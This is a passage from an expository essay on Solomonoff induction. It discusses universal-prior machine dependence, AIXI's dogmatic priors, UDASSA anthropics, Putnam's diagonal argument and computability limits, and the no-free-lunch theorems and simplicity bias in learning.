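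Sterkenburg allows that an argument for one machine could succeed, but observes that it would have to come from outside the theory. The theory recommends universal priors because they are reliable, which is true of all of them. Defenders can still say that the differences between them vanish in the long run, although Sven Neth argues that they can't do so if they also rely on computable approximations.

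### Agents that never find out

Someone examining emeralds will see the 1,001st emerald whatever she predicted about it. But an agent that acts partly determines what it observes, so a bad prior can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct that prior.

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take in actions and give out observations and rewards. It weights them by a universal prior and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and its value is this expected total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

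Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They call this the dogmatic prior. Start with an ordinary universal prior over environments and add one special hypothesis, "hell". As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, hell gives observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. If the agent ever deviates, hell gives a reward of 0 for ever. Now choose a small number ε and form the mixture

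new prior = 1/2 × hell + ε/2 × ordinary prior.

This mixture is also a universal prior, by the mixing lemma. With ε = 0.01, rescaling the weights gives hell about 99 per cent and the ordinary prior about 1 per cent. These weights don't change while the agent follows the policy, because both parts make the same predictions. Deviating yields 0 under hell and at most 1 under the ordinary prior, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. The agent will therefore keep to the policy whenever it expects the policy to yield more than 0.01, which means it could collect 0.02 for ever even if an action it has never tried would have yielded 1.

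Such an agent may still predict well. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, even with a dogmatic prior. The agent comes to predict everything it sees accurately, but it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. The machine reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's m actions before the environment receives them. The observations and rewards then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

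These constructions weaken the claim that AIXI is an ideal agent. One version of that claim uses a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If AIXI uses a suitable dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Even with AIXI unchanged, its score is almost 0 if the measure's prior puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets nearly the top score under some universal prior.

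A second claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true whichever machine one chooses, but Leike and Hutter prove that it is true of every policy. If a rival policy differs from a given one, the two choose different actions after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the original policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no remaining optimality result is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

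Hutter had suggested accepting a machine only if a reference machine can imitate it with a short prefix, and one might also require a short prefix in the other direction. The second requirement excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because its machine needs m bits to imitate the ordinary one. But both requirements could easily admit the dogmatic prior, which is the more harmful prior. With ε = 0.01, its machine needs at most 7 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the prefix mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which needn't take many bits if the policy is "do nothing". Applying these requirements also means choosing a reference machine.

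A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to an agent like AIXI, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whichever universal machine is used. But Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap it can't escape, since the best possible value inside the trap is easy to achieve.

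The problem doesn't arise in some restricted classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to any situation and so never makes an irreversible mistake. If a Bayesian agent in this class also looks further and further ahead as time goes on, its performance converges on the best possible. But restricting the environments in this way gives up the breadth that made the universal prior attractive.

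### Weighing observers

The choice of machine is also crucial in anthropics, where some writers use the universal prior to weigh hypotheses about which observer one is. This approach is called UDASSA, from "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. Hal Finney and Christiano later wrote in its favour.

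In the picture described earlier, a program for someone's observations consists of a simulation of a world and a locator, which picks out that person's data. Two people in the same world share the simulation, so their relative weights depend only on the lengths of their locators.

Suppose a million people wake up in identical windowless rooms, numbered on the outside of the doors. Let the locator be the room number in a standard binary code that takes 1 bit for room 1, 7 bits for room 10 and 39 bits for room 1,000,000. Each occupant should then be about 50 per cent confident of being in room 1, and 64 times as confident of room 1 as of room 10. If they all bet on being in room 1, 999,999 will be wrong. They cannot correct these weights by observation, because they all observe the same things. On another universal machine, room 777,777 might have the shortest locator.

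The main reason to accept this approach is that it copes with infinity. If there are infinitely many rooms, the occupants can't all have the same probability, since equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and probabilities of zero would add up to zero. The binary code's weights for all the whole numbers add up to exactly one, and extending the building from a million rooms to infinitely many adds only about a millionth to the total. The approach therefore doesn't make anyone certain of a theory just because it predicts infinitely many people with their observations, unlike rules that favour worlds in proportion to their number of observers. It might also help with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in a very old universe and briefly have someone's exact experiences. They may vastly outnumber ordinary people, but each would be hard to locate.

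Defenders can object that room numbers oversimplify, and that the true shortest locators might give nearly equal weights to people in the same situation, which would make the betting advice more sensible. But the unequal weights are also what make the infinite building manageable, so making them more equal gives up some of that benefit. Other defenders treat the weights as how much to care about each person, instead of how likely one is to be that person. It is hard to see why anyone should care 64 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the one in room 10.

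More basically, nobody knows what the shortest locators are. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person will exist (heads) or two (tails), all with the same experiences, and that the two worlds are equally easy to simulate. If each person has a locator of the same length, heads gets one share of the weight and tails gets two, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the locator is instead "pick one of the people at random", the two people in the tails world split one share, and the probability of heads is 1/2. These are the two standard positions in a long-running dispute in anthropics, and which one UDASSA supports depends on how the machine encodes "find the observer".

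Christiano's favourite example has the same weakness. He considers a computer, two atoms thick, that runs a conscious mind and then splits into two computers, each a single atom thick. It would be odd if the split doubled the weight of the mind's experiences. He argues that it doesn't, because each layer already had its own locator before the split. His argument assumes that locators pick out layers of atoms. Locators that picked out whole computers, or patterns of cause and effect, could give a different result.

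The division of a program into a world and a locator is also a guess. The shortest program for someone's observations might mix the two, and then comparing locators on their own would make no sense. Even if the division is right, the shortest locators would probably use the terms of physics, in which a particle should be easier to pick out than a person's stream of experience. The argument that agents inside the universal prior would steer its predictions also relies on assumptions about how programs pick out data.

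In practice, people who don't know the shortest locator can treat observers in the same situation equally unless they have some reason not to. This is sensible, but they would have done the same without a universal prior. A rough Bayesian calculation about a medical test is useful because it resembles the ideal one. UDASSA has no such rough version, and people can only guess what the full calculation would give on a machine that nobody has specified. One can accept Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning and still doubt that it helps much with anthropics.

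## Why no computable learner inherits the full guarantee

Even if everyone agreed on a universal machine, no computer could finish calculating Solomonoff's predictions. A computable learner that kept his guarantee would need a total loss within a fixed number of bits of every computable predictor's, and so would have to learn every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable learner can do this.

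### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Carnap's inductive logic. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine and set two conditions for one. It should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to compute its predictions.

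Nothing meets both conditions, because for any computable predictor we can build a sequence that defeats it. We compute the probability the predictor gives to each possible first bit and write down the less probable one, or 0 if they are equal. We then show the predictor that bit and do the same for the second bit, and so on. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so its loss is at least one bit on every prediction. But the sequence is computable, since a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying the same rule. Predicting with that program would incur no loss, so the predictor's regret after n bits is at least n, and no fixed bound can hold.

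One simple predictor just counts frequencies. It uses Laplace's rule, under which the probability that the next bit is 1 is (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2).

| Data so far | Probability of 1 | Bit written | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

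The sequence alternates. After six bits, the frequency counter has lost 7.13 bits, slightly more than the 6 it would have lost by giving every bit a probability of one half. It will never give the correct value of any later bit a probability above one half.

A frequency counter is a crude learner, and this failure is easy to repair by mixing the counter half and half with the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 0. The repaired predictor learns 010101… quickly, but the same construction still yields a sequence that it never learns. The predictor gives 0 a probability of 3/4 at the first step, so the construction writes 1. This eliminates the alternating hypothesis and leaves only the frequency counter, so the full sequence is 10 followed by 010101… repeating. Adding that sequence to the mixture would produce a new predictor, which would fail on another sequence built the same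 way.

No computable predictor can make all the repairs at once by mixing every computable sequence. Building that mixture would require a list of all and only the programs that keep printing forever. No program can produce such a list, because the mixture based on it would be a computable predictor of the kind that Putnam ruled out.

The universal prior M gives every computable sequence some positive weight, so Putnam's argument also shows that M is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) give the short proof in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If M were computable, we could compute the sequence that defeats it, and M would give its first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). But by domination, that probability can never fall below the fixed weight of the program that prints the sequence.

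Carnap responded by narrowing his aim. He wanted his logic to learn only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example of a pattern it would miss was a sequence with red in every prime-numbered position. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, but Putnam thought that working scientists could establish it and that a reconstruction of their methods should therefore be able to as well. Carnap's narrower aim is at least achievable, since a computable mixture can cover the laws he had in mind.

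Putnam also thought that scientists escape the argument, because they predict with the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far and will settle on the true one if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the proposals come from outside this method. If a computer generates them, it will miss some computable hypotheses. If they come from an incomputable source, which creative intuition might be, a Bayesian could use the same source and add hypotheses to the mixture as they arrive. So the limit applies to every method of prediction, including the one Putnam favoured.

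The practical importance of this result depends partly on whether the data are chosen in response to the learner's predictions. Rain does not depend on what a forecaster's software predicts, but a competitor with a copy of the software might use it to act against the predictions. The program that generates the defeating sequence also has to run the predictor at every step, so it is slower than the predictor. Putnam's argument therefore does not rule out guarantees against rivals that run faster than the learner.

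### Levin's wider class

Leonid Levin's framework appears to offer a solution. No one can list all the computable hypotheses without including programs that stop producing output, so Levin allowed those programs too. This makes the list easy to produce. The mixture of everything on it is a universal prior that itself belongs to the enlarged class.

The universal prior M is computable only in a weaker sense. We can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a minimal program p finishes printing x. The running total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it, but we can't compute how far below M(x) it still is. Mathematicians call a quantity lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below like this. This seems to block Putnam's construction, which has to establish that a probability is at most one half, because an estimate of 0.3 may still rise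 above that.

Sterkenburg takes this escape seriously because, if it worked, a universal prior would succeed wherever any forecaster could. Mark Schervish joked that nature, as far as he knew, is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. So it is risky to assume that the data come from a computable process, but reasonable to assume that all rival forecasters use methods a computer can carry out. If Levin's class contained exactly those methods, a universal prior would be one of them and would finish at most a fixed number of bits behind any other.

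But a forecaster needs the probability that the next bit is 0, which is the ratio M(x0) / M(x), and this ratio can rise and fall even as the estimates of both numbers approach their values from below. Suppose a search for programs that print 0101 on the four-program machine from the first section finds C (random bits, weight 1/64) first, then A (alternation, 8/64), then D (silence, 1/64), then B (1s from then on, 2/64).

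| Programs found | Estimate of M(0101) | Estimate of M(01010) | Estimated probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/64 | 0.5/64 | 50% |
| C, A | 9/64 | 8.5/64 | 94% |
| C, A, D | 10/64 | 8.5/64 | 85% |
| C, A, D, B | 12/64 | 8.5/64 | 71% |

Neither total ever falls, but their ratio goes up and then down. The second estimate took more computation than the first but is further from the final answer.

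Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach the ratio from below. Their proof uses a sequence, known from earlier work, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but M's predictions for the repeats do not converge to certainty. A second predictor could copy M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and predict each repeat with certainty. If a program could approach M's predictions from below, this second predictor would belong to Levin's class, and M's total loss could exceed the second predictor's by at most a fixed number of bits. But M's extra loss on the repeats grows without limit, so no such program can exist.

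Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof using Putnam's original construction. Suppose a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so after enough 1s the predictor must give another 1 a probability above one half. We can search runs of every length in parallel, and since the estimates never fall, we can be sure as soon as one of them passes one half. We then write a 0, search for a further run of 1s after which the probability of a 1 again exceeds one half, write another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s to which the predictor gave a probability below one half. But Solomonoff induction converges on every computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

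The predictions of M are still limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually converge on the right probability. The estimates may fluctuate on the way, and their margin of error is never known. Leike and Hutter call such a program an anytime algorithm, since one can stop it at any time and take the current answer. They think an ideal must be at least limit computable to be of any use. Leaving out all the programs that eventually stop producing output would make the prior tidier, but on some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

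Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's original argument also applies if we treat all limit-computable predictors as the possible methods and look for the best one. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns, so none of them is best. The same holds at every higher level of incomputability.

Anyone using such a predictor would also have to decide, in each round, when to stop improving the estimate and make a prediction. If they follow a computable rule, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If they don't, it is hard to see in what sense they could carry out the method.

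### Neth's dilemma

Two standard objections to Solomonoff induction are that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute them. Defenders reply to the first that the differences vanish as data accumulate, and to the second that computers can approximate the predictions. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot give both replies.

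The first reply relies on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which applies because any two universal priors assign probability zero to the same events. But any usable approximation is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument it assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. A second approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies and the two approximations' predictions may differ forever.

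The frequency counter and its repaired version illustrate this. As the sequence 010101… continues, the frequency counter keeps giving the correct next bit a probability near one half, while the repaired predictor approaches certainty. Given the same evidence, they come to disagree as much as two predictors can about whether the pattern will last forever. The repaired predictor gave this sequence a probability of one half before any data arrived. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, by which a predictor that gives positive probability to something another gives zero must also give positive probability to the two being driven into maximal disagreement.

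The two approximations might come from different universal machines, in which case the grue problem could last forever. They might also come from the same machine but use different rules for cutting the calculation short. So even a convincing argument for one natural machine would leave open the choice of cutoff rule, which could have permanent effects.

A defender could require acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero, which would restore convergence. For example, if two predictors mix the same computable list of hypotheses with different positive weights, their predictions will converge with probability 1. Neth objects that all acceptable approximations would then rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. A forecaster who doubts that the excluded sequences will ever occur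 might find this assumption quite acceptable. But the forecasters would then agree because they share a list that somebody had to choose.

Neth also considers the reply that someone's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them roughly. Neth doubts that a physical being, or any machine we could build, can have an incomputable prior. Also, no one could state the error in a program's estimate of M's predictions, whereas an ordinary tool, such as a calculator that gives pi to ten decimal places, has a known error.

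None of this is a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never claimed that everyone's priors must agree. Neth concludes only that convergence is not guaranteed. Two sensible approximations might still agree on everything that anyone will ever observe, but showing this would require an argument about those two approximations specifically.

### What counts as an approximation

Writers on machine learning sometimes describe practical learners as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg argues in a 2026 chapter that this description is uninformative as it stands, because every computable predictor is such an approximation for some choice of universal machine and finite bounds.

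A predictor that learns nothing, and gives every bit a probability of one half whatever the data, can still be an approximation to Solomonoff induction. One can build a machine that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, the machine copies the rest of its input to the output. If the bit is 0, it idles for a trillion steps and then behaves like some ordinary universal machine. The new machine is universal, like the rigged machines in the previous section. The usual way to approximate its prior is to run every program for a limited number of steps. If the limit is below a trillion, only the copying programs print anything, so the approximation gives the next bit a probability of exactly one half for any data short enough for them to print within the limit. Once the limit is high enough, the other programs begin to contribute, so this approximation is an early stage in a series that converges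 on Solomonoff induction.

A machine designed for the purpose can do the same for any other computable predictor, good or bad. Casual usage is loose too. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, republished Arbital's dialogue as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), one reader commented that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences could be viewed as an abridged Solomonoff inductor. The encyclopedia, a catalogue in which mathematicians look up number patterns, is very useful, but calling it an abridged Solomonoff inductor does not explain why.

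The advice to "approximate Solomonoff induction" has a similar problem. Sterkenburg points out that it does not settle which universal prior to aim for, or which of two approximations is better in the short term. Every computable approximation also loses the reliability on all computable processes that made the ideal attractive. The remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible. Proponents would add a preference for simplicity, but every computable predictor already has one by some measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that every real learner has an inductive bias and to ask which bias suits the problem.

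The objection no longer holds once someone fixes the machine and the bounds beforehand. "This learner predicts much as a mixture of all Python programs under 200 characters would, if each ran for one second" is a substantial claim that could be false. If it is true, the learner inherits whatever one can prove about that mixture, including the regret bound. But the bound applies only against the hypotheses in the mixture, and only if the learner's predictions match the mixture's closely enough.

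### The ideal as a gold standard

Defenders can reply that a standard doesn't have to be achievable. Solomonoff took this view when he called his method a gold standard. Sterkenburg compares it with ideal epistemology, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends and which studies norms that no limited thinker could satisfy but that people can still approach. Logical consistency is a familiar example. Nobody can check all of their beliefs against one another, but finding a contradiction is still a good reason to revise at least one of them.

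The universal prior can serve as a standard in much the same way, at least for data already collected. Its total loss on a record x is −log₂ M(x), and a search can approach M(x) from below. Suppose a learner has lost 10,000 bits on a long record, and someone then finds a 2,000-bit program that prints the whole record on the agreed machine. Solomonoff induction would have lost at most 2,000 bits, so we know, without computing M exactly, that the learner lost at least 8,000 bits more than the ideal and must have missed a pattern.

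The test can expose a failure, but there is no general way to certify that a learner has come close to the ideal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm, observes that some shorter program that has not printed anything yet may still turn out to fit the data. Carr's kind of reply also requires that getting closer to the ideal be an improvement. In the four-program example, extra computing moved the estimate from 50 to 94 per cent when the right answer was 71, so someone who had to bet at that moment would have gained nothing from it.

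A different argument for the ideal compares learning with chess. Arbital's dialogue cites an essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. His reasoning was that each step in algebra follows necessarily from the last, but no particular move follows from a position on the board, so a machine could never choose one. Claude Shannon's formula for perfect play showed that a machine could choose by working through the possible moves and replies. On this view, someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. Solomonoff then did for learning what Shannon did for chess, by explaining how a machine could find good hypotheses in raw data when nobody supplies them.

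According to the dialogue, Solomonoff's theory gives no firm recipe for approximating the ideal, just as reading Shannon's paper did not enable anyone to play perfect chess. The dialogue still draws some lessons from the theory. For example, a reasoner with unlimited computing power never expects to predict worse after seeing more data, so deliberately forgetting things makes sense only for reasoners with limited resources.

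In a comment, gjm argues that the analogy is too generous. Shannon's full search is absurdly large but finite, while Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation. Shannon also described a method that needed less computation and could play a tolerable game of chess on hardware he could have built, which was enough to refute Poe. gjm counts several stages between having no idea how to do something and having a usable program, including a method that needs infinite computation, one that would use up the whole universe, and one that needs a few thousand times more computing power than we have. Solomonoff's theory completes the first of these stages, and each later one may take as much insight as the one before.

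Another commenter, John Maxwell, doubts that a practical solution has to resemble one that assumes unlimited computing power. With enough computing power, one could sort a list by trying every possible order until one was correct, but real sorting programs work nothing like this. One can reply that someone who can describe even this wasteful method knows what sorting is. I think that is right, and it is the most secure part of the comparison with Shannon. Solomonoff's theory can clarify what an ideal predictor would do even if no existing learner approximates it. For the same reason, the theory gives no grounds for expecting a particular learner to predict well.

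Changing the ideal predictor may allow a stronger guarantee. If slow programs count for less, gjm suggests, a long enough search can put an upper limit on the total weight of the programs it has not finished running. The remaining error would then have a known bound, but only relative to a predictor that is not quite Solomonoff's.

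## What bias a learner needs in order to learn anything

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but it leaves open that some predictors fail much less often than others. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s apply to every learner, computable or not, and on one reading they imply that no learner is better than any other.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

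The theorems are about supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to label the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a bowl of oatmeal that can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, where these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions that label each kind as tasty or not.

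Someone has now tried six of the eight kinds. Her results rule out all but four functions, because each of the two remaining kinds could still be tasty or not. If all 256 functions had equal weights at the start, these four have equal weights now. Two of them label the seventh kind tasty and two don't, so the probability that it is tasty is 50 per cent, the same as before she tasted anything. Whatever she guesses about the last two kinds, both guesses are right under one function, one guess is right under two, and neither is right under the fourth, so every method of guessing has an average error rate of one half.

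Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a general version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are k possible labels and all functions from inputs to labels have equal weight, every learning algorithm mislabels, on average, (k − 1)/k of the unseen inputs, whatever the training data. For any unseen input, we can sort the functions that fit the data into groups whose members differ only on that input. Each group has k functions, one for each label, so the algorithm's answer is right for exactly one of them.

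*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applies results of this kind to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. Cross-validation tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most. Wolpert concludes that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation in as many situations as it does worse.

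### Unequal weights

The person eating oatmeal can learn if she starts with different weights. Suppose she favours eight simple rules: every bowl is tasty, no bowl is tasty, and two rules for each of the three features, one in which the tasty bowls are those that have it and one in which they are those that lack it. She gives each of these rules a weight of 33/512 and each of the other 248 functions a weight of 1/512. Before she has any data, the chance that a given bowl is tasty is still 50 per cent, because each rule has the same weight as its opposite.

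Now suppose she tries three kinds of hot bowl, all tasty, and three kinds of cold bowl, none tasty. One hot kind and one cold kind remain untried.

| Remaining hot kind | Remaining cold kind | Probability from equal weights | Probability from unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | not tasty | 1/4 | 33/36 |
| tasty | tasty | 1/4 | 1/36 |
| not tasty | not tasty | 1/4 | 1/36 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1/4 | 1/36 |

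With the unequal weights, the probability that the remaining hot kind is tasty rises from 50 per cent to 34/36, about 94 per cent. The theorem still holds, because her guesses are wrong half the time when the four functions are counted equally. She does well if the simple rule is true and badly if both remaining kinds are exceptions to it. Of the 64 possible sets of six results, 56 fit none of the eight rules, and from any of those she would have learned nothing about the other two kinds.

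Unequal weights don't always make learning possible. Suppose she started from the rule "tasty if hot" and divided a function's weight by nine for each exception. She would then be 90 per cent confident that any given bowl follows the rule, both before and after trying the other seven. She might guess well, but she would learn nothing from the data. To learn, she needs weights that make the label of one bowl evidence about another.

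*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contrasts Bayesians, who state their inductive bias at the start as a prior, with frequentists, who introduce theirs gradually by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

### Whether equal weights are reasonable

Lattimore and Hutter respond to the theorem by arguing that equal weights amount to assuming that the labels are random. After a thousand years of blue skies, someone who gave equal weights to all possible histories of the sky's colour would still think green as likely as blue tomorrow. Hardly any of these histories have a pattern. Of all possible lists of a million yes-or-no labels, at most about one in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the list itself.

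Wolpert anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that some algorithms do better in the real world, but argued that anyone who claims this for a favourite algorithm must first justify the unequal weights. He added that as many ways of assigning weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting the ways of assigning weights equally is as arbitrary as counting the functions equally. They think Wolpert needs to justify his own weights. They also doubt that it means anything to say that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

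Lattimore and Hutter propose using a universal prior instead. They prove that some algorithm then has an average error below one half, but they call this result "extremely weak". The proof relies mainly on one function, which gives every input the label 1. As the number of inputs grows, this function's weight stays above some fixed positive number, while the weights of functions that differ from it only on the last few inputs shrink towards zero. Guessing 1 after seeing only 1s is therefore slightly better than guessing at random.

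Their main result is stronger and doesn't average over problems. The algorithm picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. Suppose there are n inputs, a small fraction θ of them have known labels, and the true function has a description length of K bits, given the inputs. If the list of inputs is itself simple, the algorithm mislabels at most a fraction of roughly 2K/(nθ) of the rest. For a 1,000-bit function on a million inputs, with a tenth of the labels known, this bound is about 2 per cent. If the function needs 100,000 bits, the bound is 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

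So the claim that a preference for simplicity succeeds on all structured problems holds only when the structure is simple compared with the amount of data. The bound also leaves out constants that depend on the universal machine. Lattimore and Hutter expect these to be between about 100 and 500 bits each for a natural machine, so they would dominate the bound for a problem as small as the oatmeal one. Nobody can run the algorithm, because finding the simplest function is not computable.

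The choice of training inputs matters too. Lattimore and Hutter describe a problem with the 16 four-bit inputs from 0000 to 1111, in which the correct label is the first bit. If a learner trains on only the first eight inputs, every label it sees is 0. The simplest hypothesis is that the label is always 0, which is wrong for the other eight inputs. The learner fails even though its bias is suitable and the true function is simple, because its data came from only half of the inputs. Choosing the training inputs at random usually prevents this.

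### One learner for many fields

A universal prior is only one way of favouring simple functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data from very different fields share a simplicity that a single practical learner can exploit. They disagree with the common view that the no-free-lunch theorems prove each field needs its own specialised learner.

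They begin by proving a theorem about random labels. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used to compress a list of labels. The compressed list takes about as many bits as the classifier's total log loss, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. If a 1,000-bit classifier saved far more than 1,000 bits on random labels, it would compress something that almost certainly can't be compressed. A small classifier therefore can't do much better than guessing on a large set of random labels.

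Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues compressed trained neural networks and used them to encode the labels of two standard photograph collections and several tabular datasets. For both photograph collections and most of the tables, the network and the encoded labels together took up much less space than the plain list of labels. They also turned the rows of tables into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. These networks predicted well, even though the columns of a table lack the spatial structure that such networks are designed to exploit. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general bias toward simple functions, and they also report direct measurements of that bias.

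They recommend allowing many hypotheses while mildly favouring the simple ones. For example, one can fit a curve with a high-degree polynomial and penalise its higher-order terms more heavily. In their tests, this did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as well as a high-degree one when data were plentiful, so they did not have to match the degree to the amount of data.

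This is good evidence against the idea that every field needs a specially built learner. It also shows that the labels in these datasets are not random. That is less surprising than it may seem, because people tend to assemble a dataset when they already expect the inputs to predict the labels. But it doesn't show that simplicity alone determines how to extrapolate from the data. After 1,000 green emeralds, "always green" and "green, then blue" may both have short descriptions, and compressing the first 1,000 observations doesn't favour either.

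The bias of a real network also differs from a preference for short programs. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats such a simplicity bias as a substantive assumption about which models are good, and counts the choice of description language as part of it. The paper holds that this assumption needs its own justification. On this view, Goldblum and colleagues have found an assumption that suits much of the data people work with, but the learner still depends on that assumption.

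### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker no-free-lunch statement that does not involve averaging. Every algorithm that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For some labelling of the inputs, its expected error is at least a quarter, while another algorithm that always outputs that labelling makes no errors. Putnam's result is another example.

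But many standard algorithms also take a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. It may be a prior or a list of candidate rules, and it expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. They argue that we should ask whether such an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives. One common algorithm picks the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

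√(ln N / (2n)),

where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is less than two percentage points. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most errors ends up equally close to the worst rule on the list. So there is a clear reason to prefer the first algorithm to the second, and similar reasoning favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

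This bound is compatible with Wolpert's result. It limits how much worse the learner's rule can be than the best rule on its list, but the list may contain no good rules. If the labels of a very large set of inputs are random, the best and the worst of 1,000 rules are both wrong about half the time, so the learner gains nothing by finding the best one.

Colin Howson similarly held, as Sterkenburg explains, that a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely and that suit some circumstances but not others. He regarded Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic. Conditioning shows what follows from a prior without justifying the prior itself, much as a valid argument shows what follows from its premises without showing that they are true.

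Using a larger list of rules, or a series of lists with a penalty for the more complex ones, does not remove the need to choose a model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that even the second method has no universal version. Its guarantees depend on how the user chooses and weights the lists, and these choices also determine which rules count as simple.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha to connect this with Hume. Hume thought that all induction rests on one assumption, that nature is uniform. Sober replies that every induction needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A doctor and an astronomer can each defend the assumptions of their own field without defending a principle about the whole universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this doesn't defeat the sceptic, who can ask what supports those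 assumptions, and then what supports the answer. They also note that the algorithm is hard to separate from the model in deep learning, where nobody has written down a clear list of candidate rules.

Goldblum and colleagues can accept most of this. They make the empirical claim that one model suits many of the problems people face, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask what mathematics can justify before anyone knows which problems those are. The two groups still disagree about whether success in many fields supports a general assumption about the world or only many local ones.

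### What makes a bias adequate

If every learner needs assumptions, any learner with adequate biases and enough data might be able to replace the universal prior. This claim is empty if "adequate" only means "good enough to succeed", but the regret bound suggests a more useful definition.

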